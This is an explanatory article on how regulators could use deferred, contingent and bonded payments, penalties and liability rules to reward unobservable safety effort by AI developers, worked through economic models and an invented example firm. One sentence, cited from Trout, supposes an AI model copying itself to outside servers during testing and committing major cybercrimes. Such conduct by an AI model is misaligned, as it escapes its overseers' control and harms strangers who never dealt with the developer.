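# Deferred, Contingent and Bonded Rewards for AI Safety Effort

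## The problem of paying for safety effort that cannot be seen

A contingent reward for safety is money that a company receives, keeps or gets back only if things later turn out well. Governments and employers use such payments where they cannot easily watch the work they care about. A regulator could use them with AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It would pay, refund or confiscate money some years after a model's release, depending on what harm followed.

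The case for delaying rewards starts from how little outsiders can tell about safety work while it is going on. Some of it, such as the number of staff, is easy to count. Fortune (2024) reported a tally by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. About 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do), and about 16 of them remained. Computing power can also be counted, though outsiders may not have access to the figures. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working to prevent AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1–2%. A regulator with the power to demand records could check both figures but still would not know whether the remaining staff were doing careful work.

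Documents have the same limit. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and said that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough", as The News International reported in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson called former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson is one employee with an inside view, and OpenAI has an interest in defending itself. A regulator could hold all 12 reports and be no nearer to knowing whether Robinson or OpenAI was right.

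The safety effort at issue consists of small decisions, such as whether an engineer investigates an odd test result or how long a manager delays a launch over a problem that nobody can explain. The final report may read the same whatever they decide.

### Moral hazard and the stake

Economists call this problem moral hazard, which occurs when a party takes too little care because others bear part of the loss and cannot see its effort. If the regulator could see the developer's effort, it could require it, and if the developer bore the whole loss, it would take care for its own sake. The appendix to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral hazard from adverse selection, in which the hidden information is a fact about the other party that was already true before the two began dealing. For example, a developer that conceals a known flaw to get a licence creates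 a problem of adverse selection, while one that stops looking for flaws after it gets the licence creates a problem of moral hazard.

Customers give companies some reason to be careful, since people avoid products that hurt them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this pressure works much better for accidents that harm customers than for accidents that harm strangers. One of Trout's examples of harm to strangers is an AI model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims never bought anything from the developer, so they can't respond by no longer buying its products.

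Closer monitoring is the obvious remedy, but full observation is usually impossible or far too expensive. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, accepted that complete monitoring may be possible in simple situations, where a contract can penalise the wrong behaviour. An inspector at an AI developer, however, would need roughly the same skills as the staff, and would have to notice the experiments they had decided not to run.

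That leaves the result. In the standard model, which Holmström set out in the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), a principal (here the regulator) wants effort from an agent (here the developer). The agent chooses an effort *e* at a private cost *c(e)*. The result *x* depends on that effort and also on luck. The principal sees *x* and never *e*, so the payment can depend only on the result; call it *s(x)*. The agent then picks the effort that gives the highest expected value of

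*u(s(x)) − c(e)*,

where *u* measures what money is worth to the agent. The principal can work this out in advance. It therefore looks for a payment schedule under which the effort it wants is also the effort that suits the agent best.

In an example from Holmstrom, a repairman's effort determines how long, on average, a machine will run before it breaks down. The owner cannot see the effort, so the repairman's pay rises with the running time. But running time depends partly on chance, and the repairman dislikes risk, so strong incentives are expensive to give. As a result, in the numerical version he puts in half the effort that a contract would specify if the owner could observe it.

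Companies mind risk less than repairmen do. Trout treats them as typically risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average outcome and not its spread. Holmström's model has an exact solution for a risk-neutral agent, in which the agent keeps the whole result, good or bad, and pays or receives a fixed sum. It will then choose the right level of effort with nobody watching. For an AI developer, keeping the whole result would mean bearing the full cost of any catastrophe. This is the main theoretical argument for paying based on outcomes, but its weakness is that it assumes the developer has enough money to cover that cost.

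In all such schemes, the firm's incentive to prevent harm comes from the stake, which is the difference between what the firm ends up with if no harm occurs and what it ends up with if harm occurs. A $10 million grant that the firm keeps whatever happens adds nothing to the stake. A $10 million grant that arrives only after a clean record adds $10 million, and so does a $10 million deposit that the firm loses after an accident. The firm would much rather sign up for the conditional grant than the deposit, but both give it the same extra reason to avoid an accident.

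### Paying for what a regulator can count

A regulator might still prefer to pay for inputs, for example by subsidising each safety researcher or rewarding each published test, because it would not have to wait. The objection is that people shift effort towards whatever earns money. Holmström's lecture has a version of the model with two tasks, one easy to measure and one hard. If the tasks compete for the same hours, the principal needs both, and nobody can measure the second at all, the best contract pays no bonus for either, because any bonus on the first would pull time away from the second.

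Holmström gives examples from banking and oil. Managers at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million in profit and $185 million in penalties, and damaged its reputation. Holmström thinks BP's push for successful exploration was probably one cause of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Exploration results were easy to measure, but it was much harder to monitor whether crews followed safety rules strictly. Someone with a deadline may see almost no harm in a short delay in repairing a backup system.

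For AI, the corresponding worry is safety-washing, in which a firm advertises more safety than it practises. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that insurers' risk assessments could make this less attractive. How far the worry counts against paying for inputs depends on whether paperwork displaces care. Paying for reports leads to some extra care if writing them forces engineers to run tests they would otherwise skip, but it may lead to less care than paying nothing if the engineers write them in hours they would have spent testing.

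A regulator can also combine outcomes with other evidence of effort. Holmstrom's 1979 article proved, within its model, that any additional information about the agent's action can leave both sides better off, even if the information is poor. The later lecture stated the exact condition, which is that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it adds something about what the agent did, given what the principal already knows. Suppose a householder can make a burglary less likely but cannot influence how much the burglars take. A burglary is then evidence about the householder's precautions, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence, so the right insurance policy charges the householder a fixed amount for any break-in and covers the rest.

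### Who holds the money, and what moves it

The burglary case gives a rough test for a trigger, which is the defined event that releases, forfeits or reclaims the money. The trigger should happen at different rates to careful and careless firms. Two features distinguish the instruments: the trigger and who holds the money until the outcome is settled. Who holds it determines how hard it will be to collect.

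A **performance bond** is money or a guarantee that a firm puts up in advance. The firm gets it back if it meets its duty and forfeits it otherwise. A mining company might deposit cash with a state agency before it digs, and recover the cash when an inspector finds that it has restored the land. Many firms would rather not lock up cash, so they pay a fee to a surety, an outside company that promises to pay if the firm defaults. The agency's protection then depends on the surety's finances.

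With an **escrowed subsidy**, the government puts its own money in escrow, where an independent custodian holds it until a stated condition is met. For instance, a ministry could place a grant for a chemical plant with a bank, which would release it after five years without a serious leak. The firm has little reason to refuse because it puts up no money, but taxpayers bear the cost. With a repayable subsidy, the plant receives the grant immediately and must pay it back if a leak occurs. The government then has to recover money that the plant may have spent.

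**Deferral** means paying a reward only after a waiting period, during which the payer can cut or cancel it. A bank might hold half of a trader's bonus for three years and cancel that half if the trades go bad. Because the payer keeps the money in the meantime, it can enforce the rule simply by not paying. Holmström supports the basic idea in his lecture, where he argues that pay should depend on late information whenever that information is valuable. He also commends a design by Edmans and colleagues that combines deferral with escrow, holding an executive's pay in an account whose mix of debt and shares changes as news about the company arrives.

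A **clawback** is a right to recover money already paid out. For example, a company pays its chief executive a bonus for record profits, discovers two years later that the profits were false, and demands the bonus back. In principle this creates the same stake as deferral, but it is harder to enforce because the executive already has the money, may have spent it, and can hire a lawyer to contest the demand.

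A **prize** is a payment for a result rather than for the work done, either promised in advance or made afterwards. A foundation might offer $20 million to the first team whose malaria vaccine passes a set trial. The foundation keeps the money until a vaccine passes, and it doesn't need to know how hard anyone worked. A prize depends on an achievement that somebody can demonstrate, whereas most of the other instruments depend on the absence of a disaster. Prizes are therefore more naturally suited to rewarding the invention of a safety method than its careful daily use.

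A **liability award** is the sum that a court orders a firm to pay to people it has harmed. For example, if a fuel depot leaks into a neighbour's well and the neighbour sues successfully, the depot's owner pays for the damage. Until the judgment, the owner holds the money and has usually set nothing aside. Payment requires both harm and a successful lawsuit, so a victim who cannot show where the fuel came from collects nothing. Some form of liability applies alongside all the other instruments, whether or not a regulator adds anything.

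### An example firm and three difficulties

An invented developer, the example firm, makes the problem concrete. Its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the risk from any real company.

| The example firm | |
|---|---|
| Cost of the safety effort | $100 million |
| Chance of a catastrophe within five years, without the effort | 2% |
| Chance of a catastrophe within five years, with the effort | 1% |
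| Harm if the catastrophe happens | $50 billion |
| Firm's assets that a court could seize | $6 billion |

The firm either makes the effort or does not, and the regulator cannot see which. Like the householder's locks, the effort changes the chance of the catastrophe but not its size. It is clearly worth making, because cutting the risk of a $50 billion catastrophe by one percentage point prevents $500 million in expected harm, five times the effort's $100 million cost. But the firm pays that cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk.

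A contingent payment that would change the firm's decision faces three difficulties. The first is that the harm is rare. Even without the effort, the firm will most likely reach the end of the fifth year with no catastrophe and collect whatever a clean record earns. Holmström's lecture describes a much easier case, in which results below a certain level can come only from slacking. The principal can then punish any such result severely without putting an agent who has done the work at risk. No such level exists for the example firm, because a catastrophe can happen even if it does everything right.

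The harm also comes late. Five years after a test is skipped, the engineers who skipped it may have changed employers, and the executives who hurried them may have sold their shares. Holmström thought it clearly unsound that companies in the 1990s had let executives cash in stock options so quickly, and in 2016 he suspected that the waiting periods were still too short. Those companies had results every quarter, whereas an AI developer's worst outcome may not become visible for years.

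The third difficulty is that the harm may exceed what the firm can pay. The example firm could do $50 billion of damage and has $6 billion to lose, which makes it judgment-proof, meaning that the damages a court would award exceed the assets that can be seized. Trout points out that for firms with considerable assets this matters only in large catastrophes, but those are the events at issue here. The most extreme catastrophes would leave no court to award damages and nobody to collect them. A penalty due after such an event, however large, gives the firm no reason to be careful beforehand.

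## How large the payment must be and how long it must wait

A firm weighs the cost of safety effort against what the effort saves it. Call the chance of a catastrophe *p₀* without the effort and *p₁* with it, let *c* be the cost of the effort, and let *S* be the stake. If the firm skips the effort, it expects to lose *p₀S*. If it makes the effort, it expects to lose *p₁S* and also spends *c*. A risk-neutral firm therefore makes the effort only if

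*(p₀ − p₁) × S ≥ c*.

The stake times the fall in probability must be at least the cost of the effort. For the example firm, the stake must be at least $100 million ÷ (0.02 − 0.01), or $10 billion.

The size of the harm determines whether the effort is worth buying, but under this condition the required stake is the same for a $50 billion catastrophe as for a $500 billion one. The stake is so large because the effort rarely changes the outcome. If the same $100 million cut the chance of an accident from 60% to 30%, a stake of about $333 million would be enough.

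### Reward or penalty

A regulator could create the $10 billion stake with a penalty for a catastrophe or a reward for a clean record. This assumes, for now, that the firm has nothing else at stake and that payment is immediate. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) shows that a reward and a penalty of the same size give the same incentive, even if the authority checks only some people and its checks are sometimes wrong.

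Their formula for mistaken checks applies to the example firm. When the authority checks everyone, the payment must equal the cost of effort divided by *1 − ε₁ − ε₂*, where *ε₁* is the chance that a careful party fails the check and *ε₂* is the chance that a careless one passes. A regulator that judges only by catastrophes will fail a careful firm 1% of the time and pass a careless one 98% of the time. The divisor is then 1 − 0.01 − 0.98 = 0.01, so the payment is again $10 billion, or 100 times the cost of effort. It must be this large because whether a catastrophe occurs is a very inaccurate test of care.

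The reward costs far more than the penalty. A careful firm loses a $10 billion penalty 1% of the time, for an expected loss of $100 million. It collects a $10 billion reward 99% of the time, so the state expects to pay $9.9 billion for $100 million of effort. A firm that skipped the effort would still collect the reward 98% of the time, so $9.8 billion of the state's expected payment does nothing to encourage effort.

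The $9.9 billion moves from taxpayers to shareholders, and an economist who counts both equally might not object to that transfer. But taxes discourage some useful activity. The effort's net benefit is only $400 million ($500 million of expected harm avoided, less its $100 million cost), so if that lost activity costs the economy more than about four cents per dollar of tax raised, the reward does more harm than good.

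Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest also point out that when careless parties can pass the check, a reward gives everyone a reason to enter the activity, whether or not they intend to comply. An offer worth $9.8 billion to a careless developer would be a strong incentive to enter the field. They mention an old remedy, which is to charge an entry fee. Suppose the example firm pays $9.8 billion to take part and receives $10 billion if its record is clean. Its expected gain is then $100 million, equal to the cost of the effort, and the state's expected cost falls to the same sum. But this arrangement is a performance bond with a small bonus, and the firm must pay $9.8 billion up front.

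The main argument for rewards is that the example firm, with $6 billion, could not pay a $10 billion penalty, whereas a reward is limited by the payer's budget. But a state that offered the reward to ten careful developers would need $100 billion available, while it could use the same threat on each firm in turn as long as they all complied. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010) named this advantage of penalties in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*. Their later chapter illustrates it with a dictator who has one bullet and threatens seven billion people in turn. Each submits, so the dictator still has the bullet to threaten the next. This works only if the victims know the order and cannot act together, and ten AI companies could coordinate far more easily than seven billion people.

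Another argument for rewards is that an authority that cannot tell who is able to comply at reasonable cost will punish some people who are not, as it would if it fined everyone who failed to compose good music. *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) predicts more use of rewards in complex situations, and where a penalty would impoverish the people from whom the law demands most. The argument about information is weaker when payment depends on outcomes, since the regulator does not have to specify what each developer should do. But penalties usually have the advantage that people who comply never pay them, and a penalty for outcomes lacks it, because the careful firm in the example still has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion.

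A regulator can also pay first and take the money back if it finds a violation, as with a repayable subsidy or a clawback. This creates the same incentive as an ordinary reward if the regulator checks everyone, but if it checks only some people, all those it does not check keep the money. In one of Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's examples, the regulator checks 10% of people and 20% of people violate the rule. Only 8% of people receive an ordinary reward, while 98% keep one that can be taken back. Paying first does give the regulator a reason to carry out the checks it promised, because they can only save it money, whereas under an ordinary reward each check it skips may spare it a payment.

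That temptation is one form of a wider problem with the payer acting last. After five years without incident, a government may find a reason not to pay a technology company $10 billion, and a developer that expects this will not make the effort. With a penalty, the government might be tempted to declare a violation to collect the money.

### One fund for both purposes

In *Reversible Rewards*, Ben-Shahar and Bradford (2012) propose a scheme that uses the same money as both reward and threat. The enforcer commits a fund in advance and offers it to another party for not committing a violation. If that party refuses, the enforcer may use the money only to pay for punishing it. They argue that this doubles the effect of each dollar and can stop violations that would otherwise cost too much to deter.

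For the example firm, the state could commit $5 billion, to be paid to the firm after a clean record or spent on punishment after a catastrophe. If each dollar spent on punishment costs the firm a dollar, the firm is $10 billion better off with a clean record, which is the stake it needs. The state spends $5 billion either way, about half the expected cost of the plain reward. Because the state cannot save money by breaking its promise, it should also find the promise easier to keep, especially if a third party holds the fund.

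The doubling depends on that exchange rate. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest note that the enforcer sets aside a budget for punishment, and a dollar of that budget may cost the offender more or less than a dollar. They think the design suits punishments that are expensive and bring in no money, such as an economic boycott, which may hurt the boycotting country as much as its target. The design suits an AI developer less well, because a court can fine the developer at little expense and the state would not need to reserve billions to do it. The state also cannot take more from the example firm than the firm has, however much it spends.

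### The price of delay

A payment delayed several years until the outcome is known is worth less than the same payment today. Suppose the example firm discounts the future at 15% a year, as a company might if its investors demand high returns, so it values $1.15 next year the same as $1 today. Suppose also that the state, which can borrow cheaply, discounts at 4%.

A reward paid in year five must be $10 billion × 1.15⁵, or about $20.1 billion, to be worth $10 billion to the firm today. The state values that future payment at $20.1 billion ÷ 1.04⁵, or about $16.5 billion today. It expects to pay 99% of the time, so its expected cost today is about $16.4 billion, compared with $9.9 billion for an immediate reward. Waiting adds about $6.5 billion to the state's cost because the firm discounts future money at 15% a year and the state at only 4%.

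Delay weakens penalties in the same way. A $10 billion fine due in five years deters the firm only as much as a $5 billion fine today, so the fine would also have to double. A cash bond has the same problem. If the deposit earns 4% a year, the firm would have to deposit $16.5 billion for the refund to be worth $10 billion to it at the start.

### Choosing the date

If waiting is so expensive, the state might do better to pay sooner. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) works out when to pay for an action whose consequences emerge slowly. In the basic model, an agent secretly chooses high or low effort once, at the start, and evidence about that choice arrives over time. The payer can commit to any payment schedule but cannot charge the agent, and the agent discounts the future faster than the payer does.

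The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a given record is under each choice. The version in *Only Time Will Tell* is

*L = 1 − (probability of the record with low effort) ÷ (probability of the record with high effort)*.

A score of 0 means the record is equally likely under high or low effort. A score of 1 means only high effort could have produced it, and a negative score means it is more likely under low effort. The example firm's record of five years without a catastrophe scores 1 − 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.0101.

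A risk-neutral agent should be paid only for the record with the highest score available at the payment date, because a dollar paid for that record creates the most incentive. Here that record is survival without a catastrophe. The package must then be worth at least the cost of effort divided by the score, which for the example firm is $100 million ÷ 0.0101, or the earlier $9.9 billion.

The highest available score, written *I(t)*, can only rise with time or stay level, because a payer who has waited can always ignore the later evidence. As it rises, the package can shrink. Against this, each year of waiting adds to the cost of the agent's impatience, which depends on *Δr*, the gap between the two discount rates. The best date is the one that maximises

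*e^(−Δr·t) × I(t)*.

In other words, the payer should wait as long as the score is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of impatience.

The example firm's numbers illustrate both forces. The table gives the smallest reward that would induce the effort at each date, assuming that the yearly risk stays constant and that the effort, once made, halves it permanently.

| Year of payment | Reward for a clean record | Present expected cost to the state |
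|---|---|---|
| 1 | $56.8 billion | $54.5 billion |
| 2 | $32.8 billion | $30.2 billion |
| 5 | $20.1 billion | $16.4 billion |
| 10 | $20.5 billion | $13.6 billion |
| 20 | $42.8 billion | $18.8 billion |

Paying early is by far the worst choice, because careful and careless firms are almost equally likely to get through one year. Waiting just under ten years is cheapest. *Only Time Will Tell* gives a simple rule for a similar case, in which the agent can choose any level of effort and the failure rate is constant. The score then grows in proportion to time, and the best wait is *1/Δr*, where *Δr* is the difference between the two discount rates, whatever level of effort the payer wants. With continuous compounding, rates of 15% and 4% differ by about ten percentage points, so the rule also gives about ten years.

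Even if it chooses the best payment date, the state pays $13.6 billion for $100 million of effort. Choosing the date well saves a good deal of money, but the plain reward is still not a sensible purchase. The ten-year answer also depends on the effort continuing to lower the risk. If the developer withdraws the model after five years and the danger ends with it, later quiet years provide no evidence about the original effort, and waiting for them only adds cost.

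The example firm would take part for far less than its package is worth, so the whole reward should go on the single date that gives the most incentive for its cost. But suppose an executive has attractive offers elsewhere and will accept only a package worth $3 million, which is more than the incentive alone would require. The employer then looks for the cheapest schedule that provides both that value and enough incentive. This is often a single payment, made earlier than if incentive were the only concern. If evidence arrives in bursts, as when the results of a long trial come out in year eight, it can be cheaper to pay part of the money early, mainly to make the job attractive, and the rest after the trial.

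The payer never needs more than two payment dates. It needs a certain average level of information across the payments, at the lowest average cost of waiting. On a graph of cost against information, each date is a point, and splitting the payment between two dates can reach any point on the line between them. The cheapest way to reach the required level is always to use a single date or to split the payment between two.

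This result applies to agents who do not mind risk. For risk-averse agents, Hoffmann and colleagues find that the payer should spread the money over more dates and records, and demand stronger evidence of effort for the same payment as time passes. The model also leaves out decisions made after the start. A developer that keeps updating its AI system makes new safety choices every month. Deferral has the additional benefit of giving the developer a reason to be careful with those choices too, because money is still at risk.

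### When the law sets the date

So far the payer has wanted careful work and has chosen the payment date to encourage it. A regulator could instead order AI developers to defer their employees' bonuses, as Britain does for senior bankers. The developer would still write the contract, and it may want less care than the regulator does.

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank whose shareholders want too little risk management because they expect taxpayers to cover part of the loss if the bank fails. A manager's hidden effort lowers the failure rate for years. The shareholders design the manager's pay, and the regulator sets a minimum waiting period for bonuses. The main results do not depend on why the shareholders want too little risk management, so the analysis should also fit an AI developer whose owners profit from fast launches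 while other people bear the risk.

A rule that makes managers wait longer for a bonus changes how much shareholders must pay for each level of effort. If the rest of the contract stayed fixed, the longer wait would strengthen the incentive by tying the bonus to a longer record, but it would also make the bonus worth less to the manager, who is impatient and may lose it through bad luck. Shareholders will adjust the contract, however, and can enlarge the bonus or raise the fixed salary to obtain whatever effort they want. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the rule as a hidden tax, which leads to more care only if it makes careful work cheaper relative to careless work.

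In one of their illustrations, there are two possible actions, and the cheapest contract pays out after one year for the first and after three years for the second. If the second is the careful one, a three-year minimum makes carelessness more expensive and leaves the price of care unchanged, so shareholders move towards care. A ten-year minimum would raise the price of both. Careful work generally needs a larger bonus, which costs more to defer, so at some point a longer minimum raises the price of care by more than the price of carelessness. In the model, a sufficiently long minimum always reduces effort, and effort falls to zero as the minimum grows without limit.

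Requiring a moderate minimum deferral period reliably increases care only if the manager has good offers elsewhere. Those offers determine how much the pay package must be worth, so an employer that wants more care has to make the pay depend on a longer record, which means paying later. A minimum period therefore favors more care. If the manager has poor alternatives, the employer can also get more care by increasing the bonus, and the effect of the minimum depends on how evidence of the manager's care arrives over time. With a constant failure rate, a minimum slightly longer than the period the employer would have chosen has no effect on care, and a much longer one reduces it.

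The favourable result is more secure for people who could leave for work the rule does not cover, as a bank's trader might leave for a hedge fund. AI researchers whom several companies are trying to hire seem to fit the favourable case, but a rule that covered every developer would make the rival offers less attractive too.

Adding a clawback to mandatory deferral achieves nothing in this model if the clawback applies only to bonuses. Once the law forces shareholders to wait until year four, it is in their own interest to make the bonus depend on survival to year four, so they will do so anyway. They may also convert part of the bonus into fixed salary, which the clawback does not cover. Extending the clawback to salary prevents this, and it sets a minimum level of effort for managers with good outside offers. The regulator would still need to know how quickly evidence about each kind of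 job arrives to choose the right period.

The earlier *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) adds the pressure to win business by modelling an employee who both brings in deals and checks them. The employer sees each deal at once but learns only over time how carefully it was checked. If deals are hard to win, the employer may pay an immediate bonus for each one, regardless of how it turns out. Mandatory deferral makes that bonus depend on the deal's later performance, so diligence rises. If deals come easily, the employer may not be paying such a bonus. Mandatory deferral then makes extra diligence more expensive, and the employer may ask for less of it. An AI company that pays staff for launching products on time is closer to the first case, while one that pays a separate safety team is closer to the second.

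The two models give different results for very long deferral. In the earlier one, for employees in the first case, diligence keeps rising with the waiting period until the business stops being profitable. Two assumptions in the earlier model seem to explain the difference. Its rule covers all pay, so the employer cannot switch to fixed salaries, and the employer must keep the employee working hard to win deals. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that diligence would eventually fall if the employer could gradually reduce its demand for deals. A regulator that can control only bonuses should therefore give more weight to the later model's warning.

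In both models, the underlying problem is the employer's incentives. The earlier paper notes that a large enough penalty after the event would make mandatory deferral unnecessary, if the firm could pay it and a court could enforce it. In a 2021 summary of the later work, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend that regulators turn first to capital rules, which require shareholders to put more of their own money at risk. Shareholders with more to lose would write more careful contracts themselves, and they know their employees' jobs better than a regulator does.

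It is less clear whether a regulator should use both tools together. In the earlier model, a mandate is more likely to reduce diligence when liability or capital rules already give the employer a strong reason to want diligence. In the later model, deferral alone can bring the effort of managers with good outside offers to the best achievable level, but only if capital rules have already removed most of the gap between what shareholders and society want.

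## When the firm cannot cover the loss

The example firm needs a stake of $10 billion but has only $6 billion to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis of such cases. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

The effort lowers the firm's chance of losing $6 billion by one percentage point. This is worth $60 million to the firm, but the effort costs $100 million, so the firm takes no care. Doubling the damages would not change this calculation.

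Firms in this position also do things they should not do at all. Shavell describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. If the example firm launches a product without the safety effort, the expected harm is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, but the firm expects to lose only $120 million. It would therefore launch a product that earned it $200 million.

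These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, and Shavell proved that this gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. The example firm would still expect to lose $120 million if it was careless but nothing if it was careful, so the $100 million effort would be worth making. Assets of $5 billion would be enough to justify the effort, half of what strict liability requires.

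But after a catastrophe, the court would have to discover what the regulator had been unable to see. Even if it never blamed a careful firm, it would have to catch a careless one at least five times in six to keep the expected penalty from falling below $100 million. Knowing what went wrong would give investigators an advantage over inspectors, but they would still have to work out which tests the firm hadn't run.

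*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a 2002 response to Shavell, reverses the ranking of the two rules for cases where care costs money. Under strict liability, a firm that spends money on safety has less left for a court to take, which slightly lowers the real cost of care. The example firm has a 1% chance of losing everything even if it is careful, so the effort effectively costs it $99 million, still far more than the $60 million it is worth.

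### What a bond adds

A performance bond gives the regulator the money before anything goes wrong, but a firm that posts the bond from its own assets has no more to lose than it did without one. Suppose the example firm posts a $2 billion bond from its $6 billion. After a catastrophe, it forfeits the bond and a court takes the other $4 billion. It would also lose $6 billion if it had posted the full amount or no bond at all.

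The bond does keep the money available for victims. Without one, the firm might pay its shareholders a $2 billion dividend in the second year, then borrow $1 billion against its data centres and pay that out too. The lender would have first claim on the data centres, leaving only $3 billion for victims to seize. The safety effort would then be worth $30 million to the owners instead of $60 million. A firm can get a similar result by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

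Locking up cash can even weaken the incentive, because a delayed refund is worth less to the firm than cash today. If the firm can earn 15% by investing its own money, a $6 billion deposit refunded in year five with 4% interest is worth only about $3.6 billion to it today. Losing the deposit would therefore be a smaller loss than losing $6 billion that the firm had kept and invested.

### Finding the missing $4 billion

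Suppose a surety guarantees the other $4 billion. After a catastrophe, it pays victims that amount and is left with a claim against a firm that has nothing. The firm loses no more than it would have without the guarantee, so the guarantee can change the firm's behaviour only through the fee the surety charges.

A surety that could observe the effort would expect to pay out $80 million for a careless firm and $40 million for a careful one. If it charged the careful firm $40 million less, the effort would save that firm $40 million in fees and $60 million in expected losses, which together equal the cost of the effort. A surety that couldn't tell which firms were careful would have to charge them all the same fee, and the effort would still be worth only $60 million to the firm.

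Larger guarantees can weaken a firm's incentive to take care. Shavell considered a law that forces firms to insure against the whole harm. If insurers can observe care, the example firm's premium falls by $500 million when it makes the effort, which makes the effort worthwhile. If they can't, the firm pays the same premium whatever it does and loses nothing in a catastrophe, so it gains nothing from the effort. Risk-neutral firms with too few assets to cover the harm would not buy such insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover harm that otherwise falls on other people. For the example firm, that part is 88%.

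Investors could instead supply $4 billion of new capital that has to stay in the firm. Shareholders would then have $10 billion to lose and would want the firm to make the effort, though they would still need a way to control the managers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that asset requirements may keep out firms that ought to operate. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. An owner who could easily pay $100,000 might not have $2 million. Similarly, the example firm can afford the $500 million of harm expected from a careful developer, but it can't show $50 billion in assets.

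A law could also make a parent company liable. Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that the parent has assets and can control the subsidiary. A parent with $100 billion would face the full $50 billion loss, so the effort would be worth $500 million to it. It can also appoint the subsidiary's managers and demand its records, which a surety usually cannot do.

A state reward of $4 billion for a clean record would make up the rest of the firm's stake without any monitoring. The drawback, as usual with rewards, is the expected cost to the state, which is $3.96 billion for $100 million of effort.

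### Bonds for officials and polluters

Economists encountered the shortage of cash in a much smaller setting, the bribery of officials. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed paying officials enough that they would lose a lot if dismissed, and recovering the cost through an entrance fee. Suppose a bribe is worth $10,000 and investigators catch 20% of those who take one. To deter bribery, dismissal must cost an official at least $50,000. The government can charge $50,000 for the job and return it when the official retires. Until then, it only needs to pay a yearly bonus roughly equal to the interest on the $50,000, because an official dismissed at any point also loses the final payment. An honest official gets everything back, as with any performance bond.

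The required sum is the gain from misbehaving divided by the chance of getting caught. If investigators caught only 1% of bribe-takers, the fee would have to be $1 million, which few new officials could pay. The government would then have to fund the higher pay itself, tolerate some bribery, or catch more of it. The example firm has the same problem on a larger scale.

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991 working paper; journal article 1993) applied research on employment to bonds for polluters. These bonds had recently attracted support, particularly for innovative activities whose future effects are uncertain, a description that fits AI development. The paper examined three limits: liquidity constraints, moral hazard and legal restrictions.

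Liquidity matters because a firm may have valuable assets but little cash. If the example firm's $6 billion consists mostly of data centres and chips, it can't deposit them with a custodian and also use them to run its business.

The party holding a worker's or firm's bond can create moral hazard too, because it gains from a false accusation. If a firm expects to lose its bond half the time even when nothing goes wrong, the bond adds only half its face value to the stake. This danger is greater when forfeiture depends on small incidents or an inspector's opinion, because a $50 billion catastrophe would be hard to fabricate.

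Shogren and colleagues also considered other ways of motivating workers, including trust funds and wages that rise with length of service. With a trust fund, a trustee holds the money instead of the regulator. A regulator could copy rising wages by charging a licence fee that starts high and, after enough clean years, falls or even becomes a payment to the firm. The firm would build up its bond in instalments, but it would have little at stake during its first years, when its technology might be least understood.

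### Shrinking the firm after an accident

If a firm can't put up more money, a regulator can reduce what the firm gains from carelessness. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) derives the best long-term contract for a manager who has no money and whose unseen effort makes large accidents less frequent. The manager's project earns steady profits between accidents. A bigger project earns more, but its accidents do more harm and the manager gains more by neglecting safety.

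The contract keeps a running balance, which is the present value of everything the manager can expect to receive. The balance grows while nothing goes wrong, and each accident cuts it. To make neglect unattractive, the cut must be at least

*yearly gain from neglect ÷ rise in the yearly accident rate*.

If the example firm's effort costs $20 million a year and reduces the yearly risk from about 0.4% to 0.2%, the cut must be about $10 billion, which matches the stake calculated earlier. The best contract cuts the balance no more than necessary, because a lower balance makes the firm more likely to have to shrink.

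Since the manager has no money, the balance can't fall below zero, so it must always be large enough to cover one more full cut. Suppose that cut is $10 billion for a firm at full size, and the balance is $16 billion. An accident reduces the balance to $6 billion, which is enough for a firm 60% as large, so the firm must shrink by 40%. With a balance of at least $20 billion before the accident, it could have stayed at full size.

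After an accident, payments to the manager stop and the balance starts to recover. Unless expansion is very cheap, the firm is allowed to grow only once the balance has passed a certain level, and the manager is paid only at a higher level. Growth comes first because it benefits both sides, whereas pay is a cost to the principal. The firm never closes, but if it can grow only slowly, repeated accidents eventually shrink it to almost nothing.

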